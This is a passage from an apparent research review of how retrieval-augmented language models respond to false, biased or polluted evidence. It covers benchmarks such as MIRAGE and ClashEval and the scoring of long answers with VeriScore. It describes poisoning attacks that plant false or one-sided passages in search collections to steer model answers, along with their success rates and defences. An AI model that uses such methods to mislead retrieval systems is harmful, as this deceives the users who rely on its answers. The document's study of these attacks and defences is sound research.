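Models also differed a great deal in how often they gave up a correct answer. The table covers only cases where either the model's own answer or the document was right.

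| Model | Adopted a false value despite knowing the right one | Adopted a correct value after an initial error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that a model could resist false documents without ignoring documents in general. Claude Opus adopted false values about half as often as GPT-4o, but the two were almost equally good at accepting corrections. Wu and colleagues also found that models adopted the document's value more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. This could make fabricated details especially effective, because a model has no competing answer about a commission that never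 existed. *ClashEval* didn't test fabricated details, however.

The MIRAGE edits should fall towards the credible end of the *ClashEval* range, because the rules forbid absurd errors. Models readily adopt a change such as moving Mitnick's death by one year, but it does little harm. They are less likely to repeat a tenfold drug overdose, which would do far more. Expected harm depends on both how often models repeat an error and how much harm it does, and a score that counts every false claim equally measures only how often they repeat it.

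### Passages that conflict without contradicting

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the cause of the conflict in *ConflictBank*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the answer in three ways. For misinformation, they substituted a false answer. For a temporal conflict, they also added a future date, as in "Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035". For a semantic conflict, they gave the subject a new description, so that the passage was about a different person with the same name. A Llama 3 model then wrote evidence for each altered claim in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report.

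The researchers measured how often models kept their original answers with a memorisation ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{O}{O + C},$$

where $O$ is the share of responses that match the original answer and $C$ is the share that match the altered one. For Llama 2 70B, the ratio was 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for temporal conflicts and 3.73% for semantic ones. (These figures appear to come from tests in which the altered passage was the only evidence. With a second passage that supported the original answer, the paper reports ratios above 50% for every model.) Su and colleagues concluded that subtle conflicts confuse models more than plain factual errors do.

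Another explanation is that the models had less reason to reject the temporal and semantic passages, because these could be true alongside the originals. Elon Musk could run Tesla today and Google in 2035, and two men called Elon Musk could attend different universities. A model that then gives the wrong university for the famous Musk has applied a passage about someone else to the question. The researchers did remove passages that a classifier judged not to conflict with the originals, but such a classifier could also confuse the two men.

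Genuine text can cause this kind of error too. Zeng and colleagues describe a system that misjudged a claim about job growth in the 2000s after retrieving accurate figures for 2024. The answer to all four sorting questions would be no, because the figures were true, consistent with the claim, checkable and complete. To cover such cases, a tester would need a fifth sorting question about whether the passage concerns the same person and period as the question being answered.

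More recent results complicate the idea that subtle conflicts are harder. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on six types of conflict between sources. Of the three types with a single correct answer, GPT-5 was right on 68.0% of temporal conflicts, 61.5% of misinformation conflicts and 43.6% of "inferential" conflicts, where sources disagree because one contains a faulty step of reasoning. For instance, two doctors might start from the same symptoms and only one reach the right diagnosis.

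Temporal conflicts were the easiest of the three conflict types for GPT-5, even though 93.5% of them needed at least two steps of reasoning to detect, compared with 37.1% of the misinformation conflicts. Some of the temporal items came from *ConflictBank*, but Yang and colleagues had added an explicit date to each statement in those items, which gave models a way to resolve the conflict.

Their results don't establish that faulty reasoning is more harmful than false facts, either. The inferential items include logic problems and difficult medical cases, which might be harder even without a conflict, and they average more than twice as many pieces of evidence as the misinformation items. The ranking also varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on inferential conflicts (42.4%) than on misinformation (38.6%). A fair comparison would introduce a false fact and a faulty inference into separate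 copies of the same passage. The MIRAGE protocol has no family for faulty inference, although its prompt allows the editor to reverse cause and effect.

Writing style may also matter. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) introduces MisBench, a collection of more than 10 million items that vary in type of misinformation and in style. The MIRAGE copies all keep a neutral, encyclopedic tone, so they can't show whether a model would resist the same falsehood in an angry blog post.

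### Bias from true statements

A passage can also mislead through its choice of true facts. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, studied an attacker who adds one-sided but supposedly accurate passages to a search collection. The attacker targets contested questions, such as whether governments should impose stricter limits on carbon emissions.

The attacker first asks a language model for eight passages with different views on the question and turns each into a vector with an embedding model. The next step is to find the direction $u$ in which the eight vectors vary most. Since the passages share a topic and differ mainly in stance, that direction should run from one side of the debate to the other. The position of a passage $d$ along it is its polarisation score,

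$$\text{PS}(d) = u^\top E(d),$$

where $E(d)$ is the passage's vector. Wu and Saxena compared these scores with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly 350 passages supported or opposed a position, and found a rank correlation of 0.91. The attacker picks the passage with the most extreme score and has the model write ten more on the same side, with varied evidence and wording.

The test of the attack used 452 questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the prompt included an instruction to think critically about them. Answers from three models, including GPT-4.1, still shifted by similar amounts towards the side that the planted passages supported, and the shift grew as the number of planted passages rose from one to ten.

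Automatic fact-checking did not expose the planted passages. A tool called WikiCheck could reach a verdict on only about 30% of sentences. Of those, it supported 73% in passages biased in one direction and 79% in passages biased in the other, compared with 63% in ordinary passages. A filter based on its verdicts would therefore probably have removed more genuine text than planted text. The higher support rates don't prove that the biased passages were true, since the tool still rejected more than a fifth of their verifiable sentences.

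Wu and Saxena also propose a defence, BiasDef, which looks for the relevance cut-off that best separates passages with different patterns of polarisation scores, then discards the passages above it. It does not check whether passages are true. BiasDef reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 6.3 in their main setting, but it assumes that the planted passages are the most relevant ones. When there was no attack, it also removed useful pages, and the retriever's recall fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

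The attack was weaker on narrower questions. On the contested questions, only about 2% of the planted passages were relevant but lacked the intended slant. On two datasets with less room for opinion, the figure was 20–37%. Biographies probably leave less room for bias than climate policy does, but leaving out facts can still distort them. A biography that mentions Turing's 1952 criminal conviction without explaining that Britain then treated homosexual acts as a crime would give a false impression, even if every sentence in it were true.

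### Why omission and framing are hard to detect

NLI compares what two texts state, so it has trouble detecting what one of them leaves out. The misleading rewrite of the Mitnick passage describes him as a consultant and author whom police arrested in 1995. All of this follows from the original, so an NLI model should classify the rewrite as supported. The rewrite neither supports nor contradicts the original's statement that Mitnick went to prison, so comparing the passages in either direction produces no contradiction.

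An attacker could use a selective passage to exploit a defence based on agreement. The MIRAGE defence gives a sentence more weight when sentences from other sources support it, so the passage could gain credibility from the pages that contain the fact it omits.

Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their defence can miss omission and framing. They expect it to reject the search results in such cases, because it tends to do so when sentences have few connections to other sources. That is plausible for a heavily reworded passage, which may share too few words with the others for the defence to compare them, but less so for a passage that copies several true sentences and drops one, since the copied sentences would have plenty of support.

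An invented commission can also go uncontradicted, because genuine passages don't mention it and so count as neutral. A scorer that checks each claim against the web is more likely to catch it, because a search for the Harlow Commission should find nothing and the claim would then count against the answer.

The same scorer would miss the omission. If a model reads the misleading rewrite and writes that Mitnick was a consultant and author whom police arrested in 1995, all its claims are correct. Some scores also reward the number of correct claims, so they would penalise the omission if it left the answer with too few. But the model could reach the same number by adding other true details, such as Mitnick's date of birth.

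Framing doesn't always involve a claim. In one failure that Zeng and colleagues describe, a model treated a Reddit user's question, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", as evidence of a tax increase. A question is neither true nor false, so a fact-checker has nothing to verify. In another post, the writer complained about unemployment but conceded that official reports showed more jobs. GPT-4o and Mistral judged the claim about new jobs correctly despite the complaint, but other models did not.

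Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring one-sidedness, using questions on which several viewpoints were legitimate. They estimated each source's contribution by how much more probable the answer became when a model could see that source, averaged over different combinations of the others. They then scored how unequal the contributions were, from 0 if all sources contributed equally to 100 if one source contributed everything. The results show that a model can take nearly every claim from its sources and still rely too heavily on some of them. On questions about opposing perspectives, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had the best-supported answers of the seven models, with evidence for 92.5% of its claims, but its sources' contributions were the second most unequal, at 34.5.

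This measure compares the sources only with one another. If all 20 passages about Mitnick leave out his conviction, an answer that draws on them equally will leave it out too. A benchmark could detect the omission by comparing the answer with the unedited passages, which a deployed system would not have.

The MIRAGE evaluation scores claims one by one, so a passage that misled only by omission might barely affect the results. Requiring a false fact in every "misleading" passage avoids this problem, but a lower score may then be due to the false fact rather than the framing.

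## Clean, mixed and fully polluted evidence sets

Eletter and colleagues mix their four kinds of edit in every test that includes false passages, so their tests vary the number of false passages rather than the kind of edit. A model answers each question four times: with no passages, with 20 unedited ones, with ten unedited and ten false ones, and with 20 false ones.

### Three sets from one pool

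Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the passages retrieved for a question $q$, and let $\tilde p_i$ be the false copy of $p_i$. For a polluted share $\alpha$, the tester picks $\alpha k$ of the $k$ positions at random. If $S$ is the set of chosen positions, the model reads

$$D_\alpha(q) = \{\tilde p_i : i \in S\} \cup \{p_i : i \notin S\}, \qquad |S| = \alpha k.$$

In MIRAGE, $k$ is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0 (clean), 0.5 (mixed) or 1 (fully polluted). Each false copy replaces its original, so the amount of text stays about the same. If the false copy of an encyclopedia passage gives Turing's birthplace as Manchester, the model can learn the true birthplace only from another passage.

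All three sets come from the same stored Google results, so every model reads the same text even if the web pages later change. "Clean" means only that nobody edited the passages, not that anyone checked them. The paper doesn't give the number of results stored per question, so it is unclear how selective the ranking was.

The 766 questions come from four existing sets. Biography has 183 questions about the people from the FACTSCORE study. LongFact has 250 questions on subjects such as the International Criminal Court and the America's Cup. FAVA has 100 questions from a project on finding and correcting errors in model output, and AlpacaFact has 233 requests from a general collection of user instructions. The paper's averages give each set equal weight, so one FAVA question counts as much as two and a half LongFact questions.

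(The number of questions behind each score is slightly uncertain. Eletter and colleagues set aside a fifth of every set to tune their defence and exclude it from the evaluation, but one of their result tables covers all 250 LongFact questions.)

### How vanilla RAG scores

The scores below are VeriScore F1@K percentages. An answer scores higher when web evidence supports a larger share of its claims and when it includes enough supported claims. The last column is the midpoint of the clean and fully polluted scores.

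| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Mixed | Fully polluted | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.88 | 85.32 | 53.88 | 39.87 | 62.60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.33 | 82.69 | 54.40 | 37.69 | 60.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.62 | 70.64 | 41.71 | 25.11 | 47.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.73 | 82.15 | 45.12 | 32.67 | 57.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.75 | 72.11 | 46.64 | 30.89 | 51.50 |

Unedited passages raise every model's average score, by about 2 points for Llama and Qwen3 and about 12 for Mistral and GPT-5-mini. When half the passages are false, every model scores 16 to 27 points lower than it does with no passages. When all are false, the gap is 33 to 44 points. The models are all small and none is current, but the two OpenAI models both lose about 45 points between the clean and fully polluted sets, so the newer one is no more resistant than the older one.

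A second table in the paper differs from these figures in three places. It gives Mistral 27.64 on fully polluted FAVA instead of 47.64, and it gives Qwen3 higher clean scores on Biography (70.82 instead of 62.18) and AlpacaFact (70.08 instead of 60.79). Mistral's lower score is more plausible, because 47.64 would mean that the model did better with 20 false FAVA passages than with ten, where it scored 41.54. Using the second table's figures would lower Mistral's fully polluted average to 27.67 and raise Qwen3's clean average to 76.59. These differences don't change the overall pattern, but they affect some of the calculations below.

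### The first ten false passages do more damage

All five models score lower on the mixed set than the midpoint between their clean and fully polluted scores, which is where they would score if every false passage did the same damage. GPT-4o-mini loses 31.4 points when the first ten passages become false and another 14.0 when the remaining ten do. Across the models, the first ten account for between 62% and 75% of the total loss. Mistral and Qwen3 also score below the midpoint when their alternative figures are used.

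The pattern is less regular within individual question sets. Of the 20 combinations of model and question set, 16 have a mixed score below the midpoint. Three of the four exceptions are on AlpacaFact, and the other is Llama on LongFact.

A simple calculation shows one way the first half could cost more. Suppose that $m$ of the 20 passages report the same fact, that every false copy gets this fact wrong, and that the model gets it wrong if even one of the $m$ passages does. With ten of the 20 passages false, the chance of an error is

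$$1 - \binom{20-m}{10}\Big/\binom{20}{10},$$

which is 50% for $m = 1$, 76% for $m = 2$ and 89% for $m = 3$. With all 20 false, it is 100%. A fact that appears in two passages would therefore suffer 76% of its eventual damage by the halfway point, close to the top of the range for the five models. If the models instead sided with the majority, a fact that appeared in three passages would suffer only half its damage by then, and the mixed score would fall on the midpoint.

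So the results are more consistent with a model that one dissenting passage can mislead than with a model that follows the majority of its passages, but they don't prove it. A real edit changes only some of the facts in a passage, and a model could also lose points by leaving out facts on which its passages disagree. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the model lost points by making false claims that match the edits or by omitting true ones.

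### How much pollution cancels the benefit of searching?

The scores also allow a rough estimate of the polluted share at which retrieval stops helping. Let $N$ be the score with no retrieval, $C$ the clean score and $M$ the mixed score. If the score falls in a straight line between a share of 0 and a share of 0.5, it reaches $N$ at

$$\alpha^* = 0.5 \times \frac{C - N}{C - M}.$$

For GPT-4o-mini this is $0.5 \times 9.44 / 31.44$, or about 15%, which is three passages out of 20. The same calculation gives 22% for GPT-5-mini, 17% for Mistral, 5% for Qwen3 and 3% for Llama. With the alternative clean scores, the figure for Qwen3 would be 11%.

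The average hides large differences between the question sets. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Question set | No retrieval | Clean | Mixed | Fully polluted | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 86.90 | 89.80 | 58.24 | 49.11 | 5% |
| AlpacaFact | 76.41 | 79.57 | 58.92 | 52.90 | 8% |
| FAVA | 81.20 | 87.36 | 55.79 | 34.83 | 10% |
| Biography | 58.99 | 84.53 | 42.56 | 22.65 | 30% |

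GPT-4o-mini already answers LongFact questions well from its training, so accurate passages add only 3 points, and a single false one could cancel the gain. On Biography, accurate passages add more than 25 points, and it takes about six false ones to cancel that. The model also loses most on Biography when every passage is false, presumably because it has little knowledge of its own to counter them. The share of false passages needed to cancel the gain should be higher still when a company uses RAG on private files, because the model could answer almost nothing without them.

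The 15% estimate assumes a straight line, which nobody tested. A quadratic curve through all three of GPT-4o-mini's average scores puts the break-even point at 12%. If a small minority of false passages had little effect and scores then fell sharply as the share grew, the break-even point could be much closer to 50%. The scores are also medians across questions, and a median can drop abruptly once more than half of the answers are badly affected. The 15% figure suggests that a modest amount of pollution may be enough, but it does not establish a safe limit.

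### What each set tests

The clean set is used to test whether giving a model unedited passages improves its score, and sometimes it doesn't. Llama scored slightly lower with these passages than without them on both LongFact (84.69, down from 86.10) and AlpacaFact (60.18, down from 62.90).

A system can score well on the fully polluted set by ignoring its evidence. GPT-4o-mini scores 39.87 when it reads the 20 false passages and 75.88 when it reads nothing, so a defence that discarded every search result would nearly double the model's score. It would also lose the 9 points that accurate passages add, so a fully polluted score means little without the clean score. The MIRAGE defence's good scores on the fully polluted set come from the model's parametric knowledge, because the defence rejected the passages for every question.

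Only the mixed set tests whether a system can select the genuine passages. Ten of its 20 passages are unedited, and a system that could pick them out should do better than one that uses all the passages or none. How much better is unknown, because Eletter and colleagues did not test the ten unedited passages on their own. Without that control, the drop from clean to mixed also combines the effect of adding ten false passages with the effect of losing ten genuine ones.

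The score to beat on the mixed set is therefore the no-retrieval baseline, not vanilla RAG. Eletter and colleagues ran ten earlier methods, some designed to resist bad evidence, with GPT-4o-mini. Several scored much higher than vanilla RAG, but none reached the no-retrieval baseline on any of the four question sets, even with half the evidence unedited. Reporting only the improvement over vanilla RAG would make these methods look useful when answering without retrieval would have worked better.

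Another experiment suggests that the polluted share does not fully describe the evidence. Eletter and colleagues gave two models all 40 passages at once, the 20 originals and their 20 false copies. The share was still 50%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 70.90 on LongFact, compared with 58.24 on the mixed set. GPT-5-mini also did better, and the gains across LongFact and FAVA ranged from 8 to 15 points. With 40 passages, the model had every true fact available and could compare each false passage with its original, which real searches seldom allow.

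### Why three points are not a dose curve

A comparison of clean, mixed and fully polluted evidence sets includes only one level of pollution between the extremes, so it can't show whether the damage from false passages builds steadily or appears only past a threshold.

Testing another proportion of false passages helps only if the measurements are precise enough. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested four proportions on 100 short factual questions about common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The results cover only questions that the model had answered correctly with no passages. The counts below are converted from the reported rates.

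| False passages out of three | GPT-4o: wrong answers out of 74 | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong answers out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 20 |
| 1 | 31 | 23 |
| 2 | 34 | 28 |
| 3 | 42 | 27 |

For GPT-4o, the last false passage did the most damage, the opposite of the MIRAGE pattern. One possible reason is that one true passage can be enough to get a one-sentence answer right, whereas a biography needs dozens of correct facts. But the differences are tiny. The sharp break Yigit-Sert describes for Llama when two of the three passages are false consists of five questions. Genuine Wikipedia passages had a larger effect, turning 28 of GPT-4o's 74 correct answers into wrong ones (first row). Making all three passages false added only 14 more. Some of the Wikipedia passages probably didn't contain the answer, so this experiment mixes the harm from false text with the harm from unhelpful text.

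A test can vary the share of false passages while keeping the total number fixed, as MIRAGE and Yigit-Sert do, so that each false passage replaces a genuine one. It can also keep all the genuine passages and add false ones. Using RAMDocs, the dataset that mixes ambiguity, misinformation and noise, Wang and colleagues started with two accurate documents per question and added one, two or three false ones. A Llama 3.3 70B model that read all the documents together lost 46% of its performance. The false share rose from a third to three fifths, but the total also grew from three documents to five, so the longer prompt may have contributed to the loss.

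Adding false passages can also bring in more genuine ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules and cites its sources. When the number of planted passages rose from one to five, their share of the citations rose from about 22% to 42%, and the number of accurate citations per answer doubled from about 3.5 to 7. The attack still succeeded more often, despite the additional accurate evidence.

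For short questions, a single false passage may be enough to produce a wrong answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), five planted passages led a system to give the planted answer to 92 of 100 questions. The researchers then repeated those 92 questions with only one of the five passages at a time, and in 91 cases at least one passage was enough on its own. If that is typical, the number of false passages matters little for short answers beyond whether there are any. Long answers can worsen more gradually, since each false passage can affect different claims.

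### When retrieval decides the share

MIRAGE sets the polluted share of the prompt directly. Someone who puts a false page on the web can affect only the collection, and the retriever determines how much of the polluted text reaches the model. The polluted share of the prompt can therefore differ greatly from that of the collection.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, compared the share of planted documents in a collection with their share of the search results. They used SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, and wrote five documents to match each of 300 questions. The five documents for a single question made up only 0.1% of the collection, but they took up an average of 5.0 of the top ten results from a retriever that combined two ranking methods. Adding the documents for all 300 questions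 at once raised the planted share of the collection more than 200-fold, to 22%, but the average number in the top ten rose only to 6.3, so what a model would read changed little. Sung and colleagues did not generate any answers, so their results cover only retrieval.

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* shows the effect on answers most clearly. Fake passages made up about 0.1% or less of both the Wikipedia collection and a collection of 3.3 million news passages. Even so, accuracy on short questions fell by 14% to 87% when the fakes were deliberate. The size of the drop depended on the retriever, the model that read the passages and how the fakes were written.

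The fakes closest to minimal edits were the lightly edited copies of genuine articles. Adding them to Wikipedia reduced the share of exactly correct answers as follows.

| Retriever and reader | Passages read | Clean | With lightly edited fakes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, FiD | 100 | 49.7% | 42.8% | 14% |
| BM25, FiD | 100 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 21% |
| Dense, GPT-3.5 | 10 | 37.1% | 27.3% | 26% |
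| BM25, GPT-3.5 | 10 | 28.2% | 19.2% | 32% |

FiD is an older question-answering model that extracts short answers from many passages at once. There were only about 1.5 fake passages per question, so FiD was usually reading one or two fakes written for the question among 100 passages. In MIRAGE terms, a polluted share of 1% or 2% made FiD lose a seventh of its correct answers. This comparison needs some care because the fakes targeted the exact fact the question asked for, while a MIRAGE edit can change any fact in the passage, including one the answer may not use.

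When Pan and colleagues varied the number of passages a system read, this made little difference and sometimes made things worse. Reading more passages might dilute the fakes, but it also brings in fakes that the retriever ranked lower. With the dense retriever, the share of Wikipedia questions with at least one lightly edited fake in the evidence rose from 67% for the top ten passages to 92% for the top 100. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) similarly notes that the number of passages retrieved, $k$, affects whether false documents compete with accurate ones or dominate them.

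The amount of accurate text in a collection also matters. Pan and colleagues found that performance fell more on news questions than on Wikipedia questions overall, and suggested that the news collection had fewer accurate passages to compete with the fakes. The top 100 passages contained the right answer for 58% of the news questions and 83% of the Wikipedia questions.

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 published attacks on five standard question sets. Seven were designed to make a system give a particular false answer, and six to make it refuse to answer. They then repeated the tests on expanded versions of each set, with either five or 30 extra correct texts per targeted question. The system retrieved five texts and answered with GPT-4o-mini.

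The table compares two of the attacks, using 100 questions from Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG plants ordinary-looking false texts, and CorruptRAG-AK is designed so that each planted text can work on its own. "Share" is the average fraction of the five retrieved texts that were planted, and "success" is how often the system gave the planted answer.

| Correct texts added per question | PoisonedRAG: share | PoisonedRAG: success | CorruptRAG-AK: share | CorruptRAG-AK: success |
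|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| 5 | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

Both attacks become much weaker as correct texts push the planted ones out of the top five places. But the share of planted texts explains little by itself. With five correct texts added, CorruptRAG-AK filled fewer of those places than PoisonedRAG but succeeded more than four times as often. On questions from the Bing search engine, CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded 44% of the time after the researchers added 30 correct texts per question. A fixed share of 50% could therefore be a mild problem or a severe one, depending on what the false passages contain.

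Zhang and colleagues conclude that a collection with more redundant correct text gives passive protection. This is plausible, but the expanded sets probably exaggerate the effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote the extra texts to support the correct answer, and the researchers put the question at the start of each one so that the retriever would rank it highly. Operators of real search engines don't know which questions an attacker will choose, and genuine web pages don't open with the user's question. Additional accurate pages about Turing would help a system only if they ranked above the false ones.

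### One false article at the top

Ranking determines the order of results as well as which ones appear. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) studied the most prominent position. They used GPT-5 to build four imaginary worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, covering invented laws, companies and events, so models couldn't answer from memory. They also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without searching. That left 587 questions, each with a short exact answer.

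The models worked as agents that could search and read full articles for up to 100 rounds. They were instructed to be sceptical and to compare sources. In the adversarial condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. Everything else stayed available, including several accurate articles that agreed with each other. Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

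| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models could hardly answer anything in either condition, so the evidence of harm comes from the other four. All six are older than today's leading models. The article misled people far less. On a sample of 50 questions from one of the worlds, their accuracy was 98% with a normal search and 93% with the false article on top. The agents barely changed how they searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question in the normal condition and 6.61 with the false article. In some runs it read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false answer.

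One false article in a list of ten results is a polluted share of 10%. On the straight line used earlier, that share would lower GPT-4o-mini's score in the MIRAGE test by about 6 points, whereas GPT-5 lost 47 points in this experiment. Several differences could explain the gap. In the GPT-5 experiment, the false article addressed the exact question, a single wrong fact made the whole answer wrong, and the model had no parametric knowledge to use instead.

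The article was also far from a minimal edit. In the published example, the question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. The false article gives a figure of \$8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and claims that the "much-cited" figure of \$2.5 million comes from an old draft. An agent that later found the true figure would already have a reason to ignore it. A near-copy of an accurate article with only the figure changed might have been less persuasive.

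Shah and Ozgur tested the article only at the top of the list, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. They call the result a lower bound on vulnerability, but the top is probably the most damaging position for a single article, which would make the result closer to an upper bound.

The MIRAGE paper also claims, in its first figure, that one prominent falsehood can mislead a model, which it calls "a single high-scoring polluted document". The MIRAGE sets don't test that case, because every set with any false passages has at least ten. With ten chosen at random, about 89% of questions have at least one false passage among the top three. But the top passage itself should be false for about half of the questions and unedited for the rest. If the prompts list the passages in order of rank, Eletter and colleagues could measure the effect of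 position without new edits by comparing the existing answers in these two groups.

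## Scoring a long answer written from false evidence

The MIRAGE scores come from VeriScore, a program that checks each claim in an answer against the web and combines the verdicts into one score. A low score can therefore result from a false answer, a short answer or a scoring error.

### From an answer to a score

Two earlier scorers work in much the same way. FACTSCORE reports the share of a biography's facts that a source such as Wikipedia supports. It ignores how much the answer covers, so a model could raise its score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which accompanied the LongFact questions, checks claims with Google Search. It introduced the F1@K formula, which also accounts for coverage.

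Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both programs extract claims that nobody could check or would need to. SAFE turned a description of one museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", so a single fact could count several times. VeriScore tries to avoid this. It works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that outside sources could confirm. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, and uses the neighbouring sentences to replace words such as "he" with a name.
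2. The program enters each claim into Google as a query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link.
3. A language model reads the results and labels the claim as supported if they support every part of it. "Alan Turing was born in Manchester on 23 June 1912" fails because of the city, even though the date is right.
4. The program counts the claims and calculates the score.

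A claim labelled "unsupported" may still be true. When annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 176 and contradicted nine. The other 135 were inconclusive, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which may well be true. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in the same category, so a wrong birth year lowers an answer's score as much as a true but obscure claim that the search results don't confirm.

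Let $C$ be the number of claims in an answer and $S$ the number that the search results support. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

with a score of zero if $S$ is zero. $P$ is precision, the supported share of the claims. $R_K$ stands in for recall, the share of what the answer ought to contain. No list of required facts exists for a question like "Tell me a bio of Alan Turing", so the formula gives full recall to any answer with at least $K$ supported claims. Eletter and colleagues follow Song and colleagues in setting $K$ to the median number of claims extracted for each question set.

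Here are three possible biographies of Turing, scored with $K$ set to 20.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate | 17 of 20 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Mostly unsupported | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Cautious | 10 of 10 | 100% | 50% | 67% |

### What caution costs

The cautious biography contains no errors, but it scores 18 points lower than one with three unsupported claims. Whether that is fair depends on the reader. Someone who wanted a full account of Turing's life would want the ten facts it leaves out, while someone checking a drug's side effects might prefer the shorter answer.

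The formula also rewards guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{C+K}.$$

Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the chance that the claim is supported exceeds half the current score. For the cautious biography, that threshold is one in three. If its author added ten guesses and half were right, the answer would have 15 supported claims out of 20, and its score would rise from 67% to 75% despite five new errors. A model that leaves things out when the evidence is doubtful will therefore tend to score lower than one that fills the gaps with plausible guesses.

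Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5. They attribute the drop to shorter answers, as the later version wrote about nine sentences per answer, compared with 16 for the earlier one.

The choice of $K$ can matter as much as the choice of model. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with $K$ set to 64, but 66.4 with $K$ set to 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. Researchers also define $K$ differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher than the median number of extracted claims and is usually lower. If this definition lowered $K$ to 10, the cautious biography would score 100%.

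The recall formula also varies between papers. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained a model to extract and check all of an answer's claims in one pass. Their recall formula divides the number of claims, supported or not, by $K$. The mostly unsupported biography would then have perfect recall and score 57% instead of 40%, while the mostly accurate one would rise from 85% to 92%, narrowing the gap between them from 45 points to 35. F1@K scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

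A simple remedy is to report precision and the number of supported claims separately, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does, instead of using a recall figure that depends on $K$. The MIRAGE results would be easier to interpret in this form. When the MIRAGE defence rejects the evidence, it prompts the model to answer from its own knowledge, avoid speculation and be open about uncertainty. On the fully polluted sets, where the defence always does this, all five models scored 1.7 to 3.4 points higher than in the ordinary no-retrieval test. Eletter and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt, since neither condition uses any evidence. But a single F1 score can't show whether the prompt made the answers more accurate or just longer.

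### Keeping the scorer away from the false passages

The scorer must not use the polluted passages as evidence. If it did, a biography that copied "born in Manchester in 1913" from a false passage would count as correct, and the model that copied false claims most often would get the best score.

Some RAG tests check answers against the retrieved passages. For example, *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports "faithfulness", the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports. This is a sensible test of whether a model invents things, but on fully polluted evidence a high value would be a bad result, because it would mean that the answer agrees with that evidence.

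Eletter and colleagues run a new Google search for every claim in the finished answer and give the scorer only those results, never the edited passages. The scoring is the same for every evidence set, so an altered birth year in the prompt can lower the score only by changing what the model writes. They also made the scorer stricter than the original scorer. It must judge only from the search snippets, require a trustworthy source to mark a claim as supported, and reject a claim if a date, number or name is slightly off. Otherwise it could miss small edits, since a snippet that dates the signing of the UN Charter to 1945 closely resembles a claim that dates it to 1950.

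The separation is less complete for the unedited passages, because they also come from Google. If a model copies a detail from one of them, a second search has a good chance of finding it again, while an equally true detail from the model's memory may not appear in any snippet. Clean retrieval may therefore score higher than no retrieval partly because it leads to claims that are easier to confirm. And if a web page in the clean set is wrong, the second search could return the same page as support for the error. Neither problem affects the false passages much, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them and they were never on the web.

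### How often the scorers err

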